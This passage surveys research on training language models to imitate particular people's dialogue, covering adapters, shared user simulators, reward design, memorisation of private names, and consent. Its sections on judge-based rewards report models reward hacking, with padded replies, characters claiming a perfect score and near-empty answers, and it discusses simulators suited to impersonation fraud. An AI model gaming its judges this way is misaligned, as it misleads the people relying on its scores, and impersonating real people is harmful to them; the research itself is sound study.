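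These figures suggest that the models mostly lost an assistant's habits of asking questions, reflecting and sympathising. Losing those habits makes a model more like people in general, but not necessarily more like Akib. A researcher could separate these two effects by having a model fine-tuned on somebody else's chats write Akib's messages, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

They did vary how many earlier chat sessions the model received as context. More history brought no clear improvement without fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned model's performance levelled off at three sessions, or roughly 2,300 tokens. They plot this result only for Akib. The result concerns how much conversation the model reads before it writes, so it does not show how much training data a person's adapter needs.

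Some participants wrote differently to different partners. Nebraas asked follow-ups or checked understanding in 27% of messages to Nicolas but 15% of messages to Vanessa. Akib's rate was similar with both partners, at 4% and 5%. Lee and colleagues report that people vary more from partner to partner than models do.

Their evidence on models, however, comes from LoCoMo, a collection of model-written chats in which simulated speakers with different personas resembled one another. This evidence is indirect because it does not show how one simulated speaker would talk to two different partners. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models strongly adapt their style to the conversation. A simulated Nebraas might therefore also change style with the partner, though not necessarily in the same way as the real Nebraas.

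### Judges, school-board members and councillors

Merrill and Srivastava worked with much larger archives. They transcribed Zoom recordings of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, a school board in Albemarle County, Virginia, and the Waipā District Council in New Zealand. Their software identified each speaker by reading the name on the highlighted video tile, and human checkers agreed with it for 98.5% of utterances. The 21 speakers they modelled range from a board member with 60 utterances and 4,798 tokens to a councillor with 2,442 utterances and 197,770 tokens.

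They fine-tuned three large open models from 2024 and 2025, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. They also tested ordinary LoRA on the speaker with the most data in each group, and it gave slightly lower perplexity but no consistent gain in likeness.

The paper's description implies that each speaker had a separate adapter, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. Every training example ends with an utterance by one "speaker of interest", and the check on LoRA used one speaker at a time. That would be hard to do with a single adapter trained on all the speakers.

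Both the fine-tuned models and the originals received a long prompt with a description of the speaker, some of their real utterances, statistics such as how often they ask questions, the meeting's topics and participants, and an instruction to play the speaker. The comparison therefore shows what fine-tuning adds to a prompt that already combines a persona with a short dialogue sample.

Some versions also used *action tags*, labels such as "call vote" placed before an utterance to show what the speaker is doing. The results in the table are averages over the three models and three institutions.

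| | Perplexity | Fool rate | Attribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 20.4 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned | 10.3 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Prompt only, with tags | 14.4 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned, with tags | 6.6 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The abstract reports a 67% drop in perplexity, but that figure compares the first row with the last, so it includes the effect of the tags. Fine-tuning alone cuts perplexity by about half. GPT-5 chose each tag after reading the utterance, so a tag in front of a held-out utterance hints at the words that follow. A simulator running a new meeting has no such hint from the real speaker.

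On real speech, the yes-or-no classifiers accept about 87% of a person's utterances, averaged over the 21 speakers. The classifier that names one speaker is right about 64% of the time for the 17 speakers it can recognise reasonably well. Fine-tuning without tags therefore closes about half the gap between prompting and real speech on the fool rate, and about two-fifths on attribution accuracy.

The attribution figures are less certain. In a second table, which includes the four speakers whom the classifier recognises poorly, the fine-tuned models score between 0.26 and 0.33 and the prompted ones between 0.16 and 0.19. All four speakers have fewer than 30,000 tokens of data, and one is the board member with 60 utterances, so the study is least informative about people with little data.

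### What the prompt still does after fine-tuning

Merrill and Srivastava also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. These are the averages without action tags, fool rate first and attribution accuracy second.

| Prompt | Original models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.57, 0.39 |
| Without the statistics | 0.32, 0.26 | 0.80, 0.53 |
| Without the example utterances | 0.32, 0.24 | 0.73, 0.51 |
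| Without description, examples or statistics | 0.31, 0.24 | 0.62, 0.43 |
| Without the meeting's topics | 0.18, 0.13 | 0.44, 0.29 |
| No prompt | 0.08, 0.09 | 0.29, 0.20 |

A fine-tuned model with no prompt does about as well as an original model with the complete prompt. Fine-tuning and the prompt each contribute to the likeness, and the best results need both. Removing the prompt reduced the fine-tuned models' performance more than would be expected if each adapter had fully learned to imitate one person.

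Fine-tuned models did best when their prompts left out statistics about how the person speaks. The prompt for Graham Paige, the school board's chair, for example, specified responses of about 45 words and questions about 60% of the time. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that such details conflict with what the model has already learned. Models also tend to make their instructions obvious, so one told to ask questions may ask them more conspicuously than Paige does.

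For models without fine-tuning, removing the description, examples and statistics together left scores almost unchanged. Scores fell when the models lost the list of topics or the entire prompt, including the instruction that named the speaker. The paper's table therefore does not support its conclusion that these models depend on detailed persona information.

The drop without topics suggests that the classifiers recognise people partly by what they discuss. If a councillor always talks about insurance, for example, a model can get credit for imitating them by talking about insurance, even if it doesn't sound like them.

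### Whole meetings

The researchers then let the simulated speakers hold meetings with one another. Attribution accuracy, which reflects how recognisable the speakers are, rose or fell between early and late turns by an average of 0.13 for prompted speakers and 0.08 for fine-tuned speakers. In the court hearings without tags, it fell by 0.38 for the prompted GPT-OSS and by only 0.03 for the fine-tuned version.

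Fine-tuned speakers often became more recognisable as a simulated meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava think this is because the training examples included up to 1,024 tokens of earlier conversation, while a simulated meeting starts with none. It may therefore help to give an adapter trained on Marta's dialogue a real thread to continue.

Crowdworkers shown four-turn excerpts identified the simulated ones about 45% of the time. The rate was 60% for GPT-OSS, 42% for Qwen and 36% for Llama. Llama's low rate suggests that the workers noticed a difference but mistook it for a sign of a human. The real excerpts were transcribed by automatic speech recognition, and its errors may have made some of them look strange.

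The workers did not know the speakers, so their answers are not evidence that anyone would mistake the simulated Graham Paige for the real one.

### How much of a person's dialogue is enough?

The evidence on quantity comes from studies with different tasks and models, so it gives only a rough scale.

*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) tried to generate each user's Amazon reviews from only eight examples of their writing. The baseline, one adapter shared by all users, scored 33.41 on ROUGE-1, a 0–100 measure of shared words. Training this adapter further on each user's examples raised the score to 33.51 and helped 56% of users. Putting the examples in the input instead gave 33.81 and helped 61%. With so little text, prompting with the examples worked at least as well as fine-tuning on them and needed no training for each user.

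A model can learn a general manner of speaking from a few examples. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, taught the small model Llama-3.2-1B to answer in a natural, conversational tone with only 100 synthetic samples. The samples all had the same tone, which probably made the task easier. Marta's tone varies, and some of what makes her recognisable may appear in only a few posts.

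Chakravorty fine-tuned on 414 paragraphs by one author, each paired with three machine paraphrases, but the resulting rewrites recovered little of the author's style. A classifier trained to tell the author's text from the paraphrases gave the rewrites only a 0.51 to 0.53 probability of being the author's. Measures such as sentence length and comma use hardly moved towards the author's averages. However, five model judges rated the rewrites 22% lower for seeming AI-written.

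Chakravorty therefore distinguishes removing signs of machine writing from recovering a personal style, which was much harder. Models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters scored almost the same. The text was formal scientific prose, some of it co-written, and casual posts may reveal a person's habits sooner.

The *REALTALK* models, with about 450 turns per person, show the same pattern. The clearest evidence that a model learned an individual speaker comes from the public meetings, where most speakers had tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. But a large archive does not guarantee success. Pagan and colleagues got mixed results from fine-tuning on social media posts.

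Longer training can also make a model worse at other tasks. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) trained adapters to label parts of speech. Labeling accuracy rose as the number of examples grew from 16 to 256, but accuracy on general questions fell below 20% by 512 examples. A simulated Marta should have less knowledge than the model, but there is no reason to expect training to remove the particular knowledge that Marta lacks.

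### When circumstances look like character

A person's dialogue reflects who they were talking to and when, and the training loss does not separate the person from those circumstances. *REALTALK* trained Nebraas's model on the chat with Nicolas and tested it on the chat with Vanessa. Nebraas asked follow-ups or checked understanding almost twice as often in the training chat as in the test chat. Because the training data included only one partner, the model could not learn that this behavior depended on the partner.

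In another example, the simulated Graham Paige opens a school board meeting by reciting a notice that the board is meeting electronically because of COVID-19, with references to Virginia law and the Zoom waiting room. The simulation's agenda mentioned COVID-19 safety measures but contained no such notice, so the model probably learned it from the transcripts, where Paige had to read it out regularly. The notice is a good imitation for a meeting in 2021 but would be absurd in one held today, although a classifier trained on the old transcripts might well accept it.

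A developer who has Marta's messages to several people could hold out all her messages to one of them and train on her messages to the others. If the imitation is much worse with the held-out person, the adapter has learned how Marta writes to particular people as well as how she writes in general. The public-meeting study did not test this, because its held-out transcripts came from the same institutions as its training data.

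### Private facts in the weights

Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal information from its training text. Leaving other people's words out of the loss does not fully protect those people. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied names that appeared only in the input, not in the text the model had to write.

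In one test, researchers fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge letters. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and let it continue the text. Llama-3.2-1B completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, although both counts cover only 15 different names. Fine-tuning brought no consistent increase among models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, which already completed more names correctly without it.

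An attacker needs part of the original text for this test, so it resembles a determined search more than ordinary use. A name's frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers recovered it. Removing only the names that Marta's friends mention most would therefore be poor protection. Marta's own secrets are probably more exposed than her friends', because the model learns to write her words.

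Training adapters carries less risk of memorisation than changing every weight. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned with LoRA copied almost none of their training text. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) also found less memorisation with LoRA, in models of up to 70 billion parameters and with medical, legal and financial text. But Szep and colleagues also used adapters and still recovered names. None of these studies used one person's private chats, in which the same few friends and family matters may recur for years.

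Szep and colleagues tested several defences. *Differential privacy* adds noise during training and limits the influence of any single example. It reduced one count of names recovered from the discharge letters by more than 60%, but training became unstable. It also seems a poor fit for a small personal archive, where a few posts may contain most of what distinguishes the speaker. Training the finished model to prefer text with the names masked gave more consistent results.

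Some memorisation is intended, since a simulated Marta should remember her blighted tomatoes. A developer who prompts with a dialogue sample can remove an embarrassing post by deleting it from the input, but the surest way to remove it from an adapter is to train again without it.

### Consent and impersonation

The *REALTALK* participants signed release forms and received $20 an hour. The judges and officials in the meetings study spoke in recorded public sessions to conduct public business, not to provide training data for a model. The transcripts also include members of the public.

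One person's agreement is not enough to train a model on private messages. Marta can agree to the use of her own words, but each training example also contains what someone else wrote to her, and the results on names show that a model can retain some of that.

Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator trained to be indistinguishable from a specific person is well suited to impersonation. Someone could use it to fabricate messages in that person's name or commit fraud on a large scale. They used public data or data from consenting participants, and they intend their simulators for studying people in aggregate. They recommend adding hidden watermarks to generated text and developing better detectors.

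A watermark helps only if whoever runs the model leaves it in place. Chakravorty trained every adapter on a single laptop so that the author's documents never had to leave it. Someone with a stolen archive could train an imitation the same way without any company noticing. A fraud may not need a close likeness to be convincing, because the victim sees only a few messages and has no reason to compare them with the real person's.

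## Can a model trained on many speakers imitate a new one?

Someone who joined Marta's forum last week and has posted ten times hasn't written enough to train an adapter on. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which trained a separate adapter for each user, warns that changing all of a model's weights on fewer than 1,000 examples from one person risks overfitting.

A *shared simulator* learns from other people instead. A developer collects many speakers who each have several conversations. For each speaker $s$, some of these conversations serve as a history $h_s$, and the rest supply training examples, each with a context $x$ and the speaker's real reply $y$. In the simplest version, training minimises

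$$-\sum_{s}\sum_{(x,y)}\ln p_\theta(y \mid x, h_s)$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same for every speaker, and only the history differs. The model therefore has to learn how people's past messages relate to their later ones. It might learn that someone who has never used capitals rarely starts, but that someone who complained about slugs last month may now be writing about something else. To simulate the new forum member, the developer puts the ten posts in the input and doesn't change the weights.

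A simulator trained on many speakers suits people with short samples because it has already learned from others what to look for. Wang and colleagues trained simulators this way and gave them two to four past chats or two to six Reddit threads per person. The histories they showed to human judges averaged about 1,100 words for chat and 1,300 for Reddit, including what other people and chatbots wrote.

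Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* that the central challenge for current simulators is generalising to unseen users and situations. A fair test needs speakers who are absent from the training data, but not every study includes them. Studies also differ in what they reward during training and in how much they tell the model about the speaker.

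| Training signal | What training rewards | What the model receives about the speaker | New people in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Giving real messages a high probability | A short summary of the speaker's goal | Yes |
| Log-probability after reasoning | Reasoning that makes the real reply more probable | Only the conversation so far | The data do not identify speakers |
| State matching | Working out the stance, emotion and so on behind the real reply | A written profile | Only in a study with 111 participants |
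| Indistinguishability | Replies that a judge cannot tell from the real person's | Past messages and a written profile | Yes |

### Imitating real messages

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes fine-tuning on logs of real conversations as the typical way to train a simulator. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with WildChat. They trained a model to write the user's side of the conversations, instead of the chatbot's side as is usual. They trained on 343,951 conversations and kept all of a user's conversations in the same set, so the model was tested on users it had not seen.

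The simulator also received a brief summary of each user's goal, written by GPT-4o. The summary was needed to direct the simulator towards a particular task, and it was brief because the simulator merely repeated the text when given a complete specification. The simulator also learned to produce a special marker when the user would leave, because people usually stop writing without saying goodbye.

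Naous and colleagues measured the perplexity of UserLM-8b, the larger of their two models, on WildChat and PRISM. PRISM, which was not used in training, contains chats between language models and people from 75 countries.

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b, base model | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Llama3-8b, assistant | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The untrained base model did worse than the assistant here, while Kang and colleagues found the opposite. This may be partly because Naous and colleagues also scored opening messages, where a base model has no conversation to continue.

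The base model was still the better one to train. When Naous and colleagues started from assistants, the 8-billion-parameter model ended with a perplexity of 27.3 and the 1-billion-parameter model with 18.5, so the larger assistant was harder to turn into a user. The starting point may matter less with more data. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, and the assistants and base models ended with about the same perplexity.

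Stronger assistants were not better at playing users either. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it didn't know and asked for the answer. A simulator that then gave the answer had reverted to acting as an assistant. GPT-4o avoided giving the answer 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94% for UserLM-8b.

The choice of simulator changes how good a chatbot looks. GPT-4o, acting as the chatbot, solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real users attempted the tasks, so we don't know which figure is closer to how the chatbot would perform with them. UserLM-8b also made demands that were not part of the task, such as insisting that a function be called "rabbit", far more often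 than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). These demands may have caused some of the failures.

UserLM-8b was trained on many speakers, but it doesn't take a person's earlier conversations as input, and it imitates chatbot users in general. Naous and colleagues leave versions for individual speakers to future work. They suggest fine-tuning UserLM-8b further, which might take less data than starting from scratch.

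### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the reply

UserLM-8b writes its message straight away. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, let the model reason first and reward the reasoning if it makes the real reply more probable. If $z$ is a passage of reasoning, the probability of the reply is

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

This has the same form as Kang and colleagues' mixture of speakers, with possible thoughts in place of possible people. Gandhi and colleagues found it unstable to maximise directly, so they maximise a quantity that is never larger than its logarithm:

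$$\ln p(y \mid x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ln p(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

Suppose that before writing Marta's reply about slugs, the model is equally likely to produce the thought that she will grumble about copper tape or the thought that she will recommend a parasitic worm. Her real reply, a grumble, has a probability of 0.2 after the first thought and 0.002 after the second. Its overall probability is 0.101, with a logarithm of −2.29, while the average of the two logarithms is −3.91. Training raises that average by making the real reply more probable after either thought and by making the thought about copper tape more frequent. In practice, the model writes 16 passages of reasoning for each context, and training favours those that did better than the group's average.

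Gandhi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations that people wrote for research. They also trained versions of the model to get high ratings from a judge, a second copy of the same model that compared each reply with the real one. Two annotators then chose between real and simulated replies.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Simulated reply chosen |
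|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning, rewarded by log-probability | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

Reasoning improved the log-probability, but the gap between 47.25% and 49.75% in the human comparison could easily be chance, since it used only 100 replies per model. The examples suggest what reasoning might add. In one, a mother is talking to her sick child. The imitation model had her say "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child would go alone. The reasoning model had her promise to call the doctor and stay at home.

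DailyDialog labels its speakers only as the first and second, so this experiment also concerns people in general. Gandhi and colleagues expect the same method to work for an individual with enough data, but they did not try it.

### Models that learn to please the judge

The judge in that experiment gave each reply up to one point for having the same meaning as the real reply and up to one for including the same information. During training, scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, even as the models assigned lower probability to the real replies. The models had learned to raise their scores without getting better at the task, which is called *reward hacking*.

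The models wrote very long replies, repeated recent parts of the conversation, asked needless questions and put several alternative answers in brackets. When Gandhi and colleagues added a reward for suitable length, the models learned other tricks. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but using it throughout training would have cost too much.

Even the strong judge assessed style poorly. On 50 samples, its style ratings had a correlation of only 0.35 with people's ratings, so Gandhi and colleagues left style out of the reward. That is a serious gap for anyone trying to imitate Marta, because her style is much of what makes her recognisable.

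Zhou and colleagues found two more cases of reward hacking. When a judge scored simulated social encounters, the model made its characters say that their relationship deserved a perfect score. This happened in roughly 20% to 25% of cases until the researchers added a detector and a penalty, which cut the rate to nearly zero. Other judges subtracted points for each mistake, and the model learned to give replies like "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. The researchers changed the scoring and, for one group of tasks, also rewarded replies for matching the real reply in length and wording.

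### Matching stance and emotion

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HUMANLM* that imitation teaches a model how people sound but not what they think. If Marta opposes a ban on slug pellets, she might write "bad idea" or, sarcastically, "well that'll fix everything". Both express the same stance, but training on her exact words doesn't directly teach the model that.

They therefore train Qwen3-8B to work out the state of mind behind a reply. That state has six parts: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication (such as being direct or sarcastic).

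1. The model reads a profile of the person and something to respond to, such as a news report. It then describes one randomly chosen part of the person's state, for example "empathy toward victims".
2. A judge, GPT-5-mini, compares several such descriptions with the person's real reply and scores each from 0 to 1.
3. The model also writes full replies after reasoning about the person's state, and the judge scores how well these match the real one.
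4. Training makes the higher-scoring descriptions and replies more probable.

Scoring only the full replies would not show what the model needs to correct, because a reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion might get the same score as the reverse.

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on Humanual, their collection of 216,000 responses from 26,000 users, including YouTube comments, book reviews and work emails. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored how well each simulated reply matched the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for a model trained only on a judge's scores for full replies and 9.5 for the original Qwen3-8B. The imitation model scored lowest, at 6.5. It picked up people's tone but wrote too much and often took the opposite view.

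Results from Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. Their first stage of training, imitation, cut Qwen3-8B's perplexity on human text from 12.5 to 5.0. But on all six Humanual tests, the resulting model matched the real replies less well than the ordinary Qwen3-8B assistant did.

A good imitation can get a low matching score. Suppose Marta would support a proposal on 60% of days and mock it on the other 40%. A perfect simulator would match her actual stance only 52% of the time, because it varies as she does. A simulator that always supported the proposal would match it 60% of the time. Matching therefore rewards a model for always giving the most likely opinion, and HumanLM's training used almost the same score as its test.

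Humanual also doesn't test models on new people. Wu and colleagues mostly split it by date, so someone's earlier replies could be in the training data and their later ones in the test. They did test new people in a study with 111 online workers. Each participant answered questions about their values and communication style, and the researchers used the answers to prepare a profile. The participant then wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated versions.

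| Model | Rated most similar to the participant's own reply |
|---|---|
| HumanLM | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, no added training | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the judge's scores for full replies | 27.9% |

Participants rated HumanLM's replies as significantly more similar to their own than those of either other model ($p$ = 0.028 and 0.003). People are good judges of whether a reply expresses their own view, so these ratings are better evidence than a stranger's guess. The paper gives two figures for the share of participants who rated HumanLM's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to theirs, 55.9% in one place and 68.6% in another. Only 55.9% corresponds to a whole number of people out of 111.

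This study did not include the imitation model, so the claim in the paper's title, that state alignment beats imitation, rests on the automatic scores.

A judge that infers someone's emotion from their reply may also be wrong. *MIMESIS* (2026) addresses the same problem, that chat logs record what people say but not why. It uses a dataset in which users reported their own reasons for sending each message. Its simulator learns to write a hidden reason of this kind before it writes each message.

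Zhao and colleagues train a model on prediction markets, where prices change as people react to news, instead of on individual records. The model simulates the main groups of traders, predicts how each responds to the news and to the other groups, and then forecasts the price. When they used this model to generate training data for another simulator, the second simulator's accuracy on unseen users rose by 15.5 percentage points, 13.2 points more than with data from the same model before market training. This is promising for predicting how people react, but market prices contain no information about how a particular person, such as Marta, types.

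### Passing for the real person

Wang and colleagues do not require the simulator to match what the person said. In their method, Turing-RL, a judge reads the person's history and the current conversation, followed by the real reply and a simulated one in random order. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if it is sure which reply is the person's own, to 7, if it is equally sure but has picked the simulated one. A score of 4 means that it cannot tell. The reward is

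$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

In one training example, a person who types in lower case had asked a chatbot where rain comes from. The chatbot explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?" as the person's next message, but the person had asked "is it safe to drink the rain". The judge gave the simulated reply a 3, mainly because of its capital letter and question mark, so the reward was 0.33.

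Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn a reward of 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because, in early experiments, the model learned to write replies that the judge rated much more human than the person's own, a sign of reward hacking. The cap reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because a 5 still earns more than a 4. To earn the full reward, a reply must seem at least slightly more like the person than the person's own.

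The model, again Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate real replies, each paired with reasoning that another copy of the model had written to explain it. It then wrote four candidate replies per example, and training favoured those with higher rewards. A penalty discouraged replies much longer or shorter than the real one.

The data came from 1,288 PRISM participants and 1,282 Reddit users. Wang and colleagues kept 128 of the PRISM participants for testing, along with 102 Reddit users from two forums. Neither those Reddit users nor their forums appeared in the training data.

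In the human test, 360 online participants read a person's history and chose which of two replies, one real and one simulated, that person had written. The figures are how often participants chose the simulated reply.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

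On Reddit, the Turing reward clearly improved on imitation alone ($p$ = 0.0095), but so did rewarding similar content, and the two rewards did not differ significantly. On chat, the Turing reward beat both alternatives, scoring 57% with a margin of error of about 5 points. But a perfect imitation would score 50%, and imitation alone already scored 49%. Participants favoured the Turing-reward model's replies over the real ones, so it overshot the study's own standard of indistinguishability.

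In most conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as often as these participants did, so the scores near 50% do not rule out differences between the real and imitated replies.

Wang and colleagues also tried Gandhi and colleagues' log-probability reward, and it did worse than the Turing reward according to automatic judges. They didn't test the full method, though. They rewarded useful reasoning but left out the part that directly trains the model to produce the real reply, because training was more stable without it.

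Without fine-tuning, larger models imitated people only slightly better than smaller ones. GPT-5 barely beat the ordinary Qwen3-8B assistant on the automatic measure of human-likeness. In one chat, a person asked whether poor communication was due to technology or just "life getting in the way", then partly agreed with the chatbot's answer and blamed tech companies. GPT-5, imitating that person, instead wrote a complaint that the chatbot hadn't answered and a demand for "two concrete fixes, not platitudes".

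Larger models seem better at predicting the content of a reply. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the newer GPT-5.5 scored higher than the ordinary Qwen3-8B on all six parts of Humanual. But those scores measure agreement with what people said, and a model can get a person's opinion right without sounding like them.

The Turing-trained model also kept some of its advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues had it play 100 customers doing things like booking a ride, without training it further. Its average human-likeness score was 3.86 on the 1-to-7 scale, compared with 3.27 for the model trained by imitation alone.

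### Past messages or a summary of them?

In the main experiments, the simulator received a person's past messages and a summary that GPT-5.4 nano had written from them. Wang and colleagues then trained one version with only the messages and another with only the summary. All three were about equally human-like.

Their other measures gave more mixed results. One, *specificity*, measured how closely a reply fits both the conversation and the evidence about the person. It hardly changed on chat, but was higher on Reddit when the simulator had the past messages. The version with only a summary was also worse at reproducing the content of the real reply. A summary of Marta might record that she is terse and sceptical of products, but omit that she tried copper tape last year and thought it a waste of money.

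This weakens the general claim that samples of a person's speech work better than descriptions. If a good description makes a simulator equally convincing, ordinary persona prompts may fall short because of what they leave out. Wang and colleagues' summaries covered what the person repeatedly sides with or complains about, habits of punctuation and grammar, manner of expression, usual length and relevant background. The instructions prohibited guesses about demographics.

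The result also doesn't show that a description can replace a person's messages. Someone still has to collect Marta's messages before a model can summarise them. Most replies also came partway through a conversation, so even the version given only a summary often had the person's earlier messages from the same exchange in its input. Each version had also been trained on the kind of input it received, and an assistant without that training might use a description or a sample much less effectively.

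We also do not know how much each kind of input contributed, because Wang and colleagues did not report a version that was given another person's history.

For a developer, the practical difference may be privacy. The summariser had to avoid quoting the person, so a simulator could use the summary without receiving the original messages. That would be reasonable if the simulator only needed a convincing voice, but not if it had to know details such as the copper tape.

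### Training on personality types

A developer could also fine-tune a model on many people's writing, labeled by personality type, and then prompt it with a type instead of a speaker's history. Krabbe and Shi tried this in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, but it did not work.

Krabbe and Shi used the Myers–Briggs system, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions. Psychologists have criticised its reliability and validity, but its simple labels are convenient for training classifiers. The training data was about 582,000 texts, mostly forum posts labelled with the writer's type. About 13% came from DailyDialog, where a classifier had predicted the labels. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, two small instruction-tuned models.

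Each model then wrote 225 conversations between characters with assigned types, set in a workplace, a disaster area or a supermarket. Three other models tried to identify the types. The table shows their F1 scores on Ministral's conversations, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. It then shows how much the three models agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

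| Distinction | F1, original model | F1, fine-tuned model | Alpha, original model | Alpha, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert or extravert | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Sensing or intuition | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Thinking or feeling | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Judging or perceiving | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

These results are for the smaller of two adapters. The larger one and both Qwen adapters also did worse than the original model on every distinction.

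The judges' poor agreement makes it hard to say how much worse the fine-tuned models were. No alpha for either model family reached 0.8, the usual threshold for firm conclusions. For example, one character said that six months earlier they would not have believed that everyone would have to wear masks. Two judges read this as a hypothetical scenario and chose intuition, while the third read it as a practical remark about the present and chose sensing.

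Judges can also guess a character's type more easily when the character makes it obvious, so a lower score could partly reflect less exaggerated writing. Krabbe and Shi did not compare the conversations with those of real people of each type.

They suspect that the training data were a poor match for the task, since forum posts differ from face-to-face conversation. One fine-tuned character ended a harsh exchange with "Love you lots!". The labels also described the writers only crudely. In the forum data, each four-letter type covered more than 500 very different writers on average, so the model had little chance to learn what distinguished one from another. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about shared simulators that read a new person's own messages, but it is a reason not to expect a large training set to make up for a crude description of the speaker.

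## Which method does best when all are tried on the same speakers?

The studies described so far used different people, models and measures, so their scores don't show which method is best. Pagan and colleagues tried three methods on the same social media users: persona prompts, samples of the user's own writing, and fine-tuning. They had models answer 20 messages in place of each of 250 X users, 492 members of Reddit's politics forum and 59 Bluesky "users".

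Four of the nine open models were base models, and five had further training as assistants or reasoners. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. Every model wrote one-sentence replies in five set-ups, each adding something to the one before. A classifier then labelled replies as simulated or human (guessing would give 50% accuracy).

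| Set-up | What it adds | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A request for a concise reply | |
| Persona | A description of the user, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies | Almost none, or slightly up |
| Examples | Ten of the user's own replies | Down by about 2 to 6 points |
| Retrieval | Related material from the user's earlier posts | Down by a further 2 to 10 points |
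| Fine-tuning | Training on users' replies | Down for some models, up for others |

Showing the model ten of a user's replies and retrieving what the user had written on similar topics both made simulated replies consistently harder to detect. A persona description, which might say that the user is terse without showing how, did not do so consistently. Fine-tuning helped several instruction-tuned models but often made replies from base models easier to detect.

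The best set-up for each model usually lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with the persona prompt, and by 15 to 20 at most. Replies from base models remained the hardest to detect, but the classifier was still about 75% to 85% accurate on them. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the small ones.

The additions also changed which features revealed that a model had written the text. In the best set-ups, hashtags and emoji became weaker clues on X, and average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms. Toxicity remained among the top clues on X and Reddit.

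### Sounding human and saying what the person said

As the replies became harder to detect, their meaning moved further from what the users had written. The median similarity to the real reply fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. On Bluesky it fell from 0.34 to 0.28 or 0.26 (the paper gives both figures).

Pagan and colleagues then had each model, in its best set-up, write 20 candidate replies per message, and selected one in two ways. The first used a second classifier to pick the candidate that looked most human. The second picked the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply. These are the median similarities to the real reply.

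| Platform | Persona prompt, no selection | Most human-looking of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Choosing the most human-looking candidate typically lowered detection by another 5 to 10 points. The two methods picked the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. The paper concludes that sounding human and matching a person's meaning are competing goals.

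The results support only half of that conclusion. Making replies look more human did reduce their similarity to the real ones. But choosing for meaning greatly increased similarity without making the replies easier to detect, and sometimes made them harder to detect. If the goals really competed, detection should have risen. (Nobody could use this second method in practice, because it requires the real reply.)

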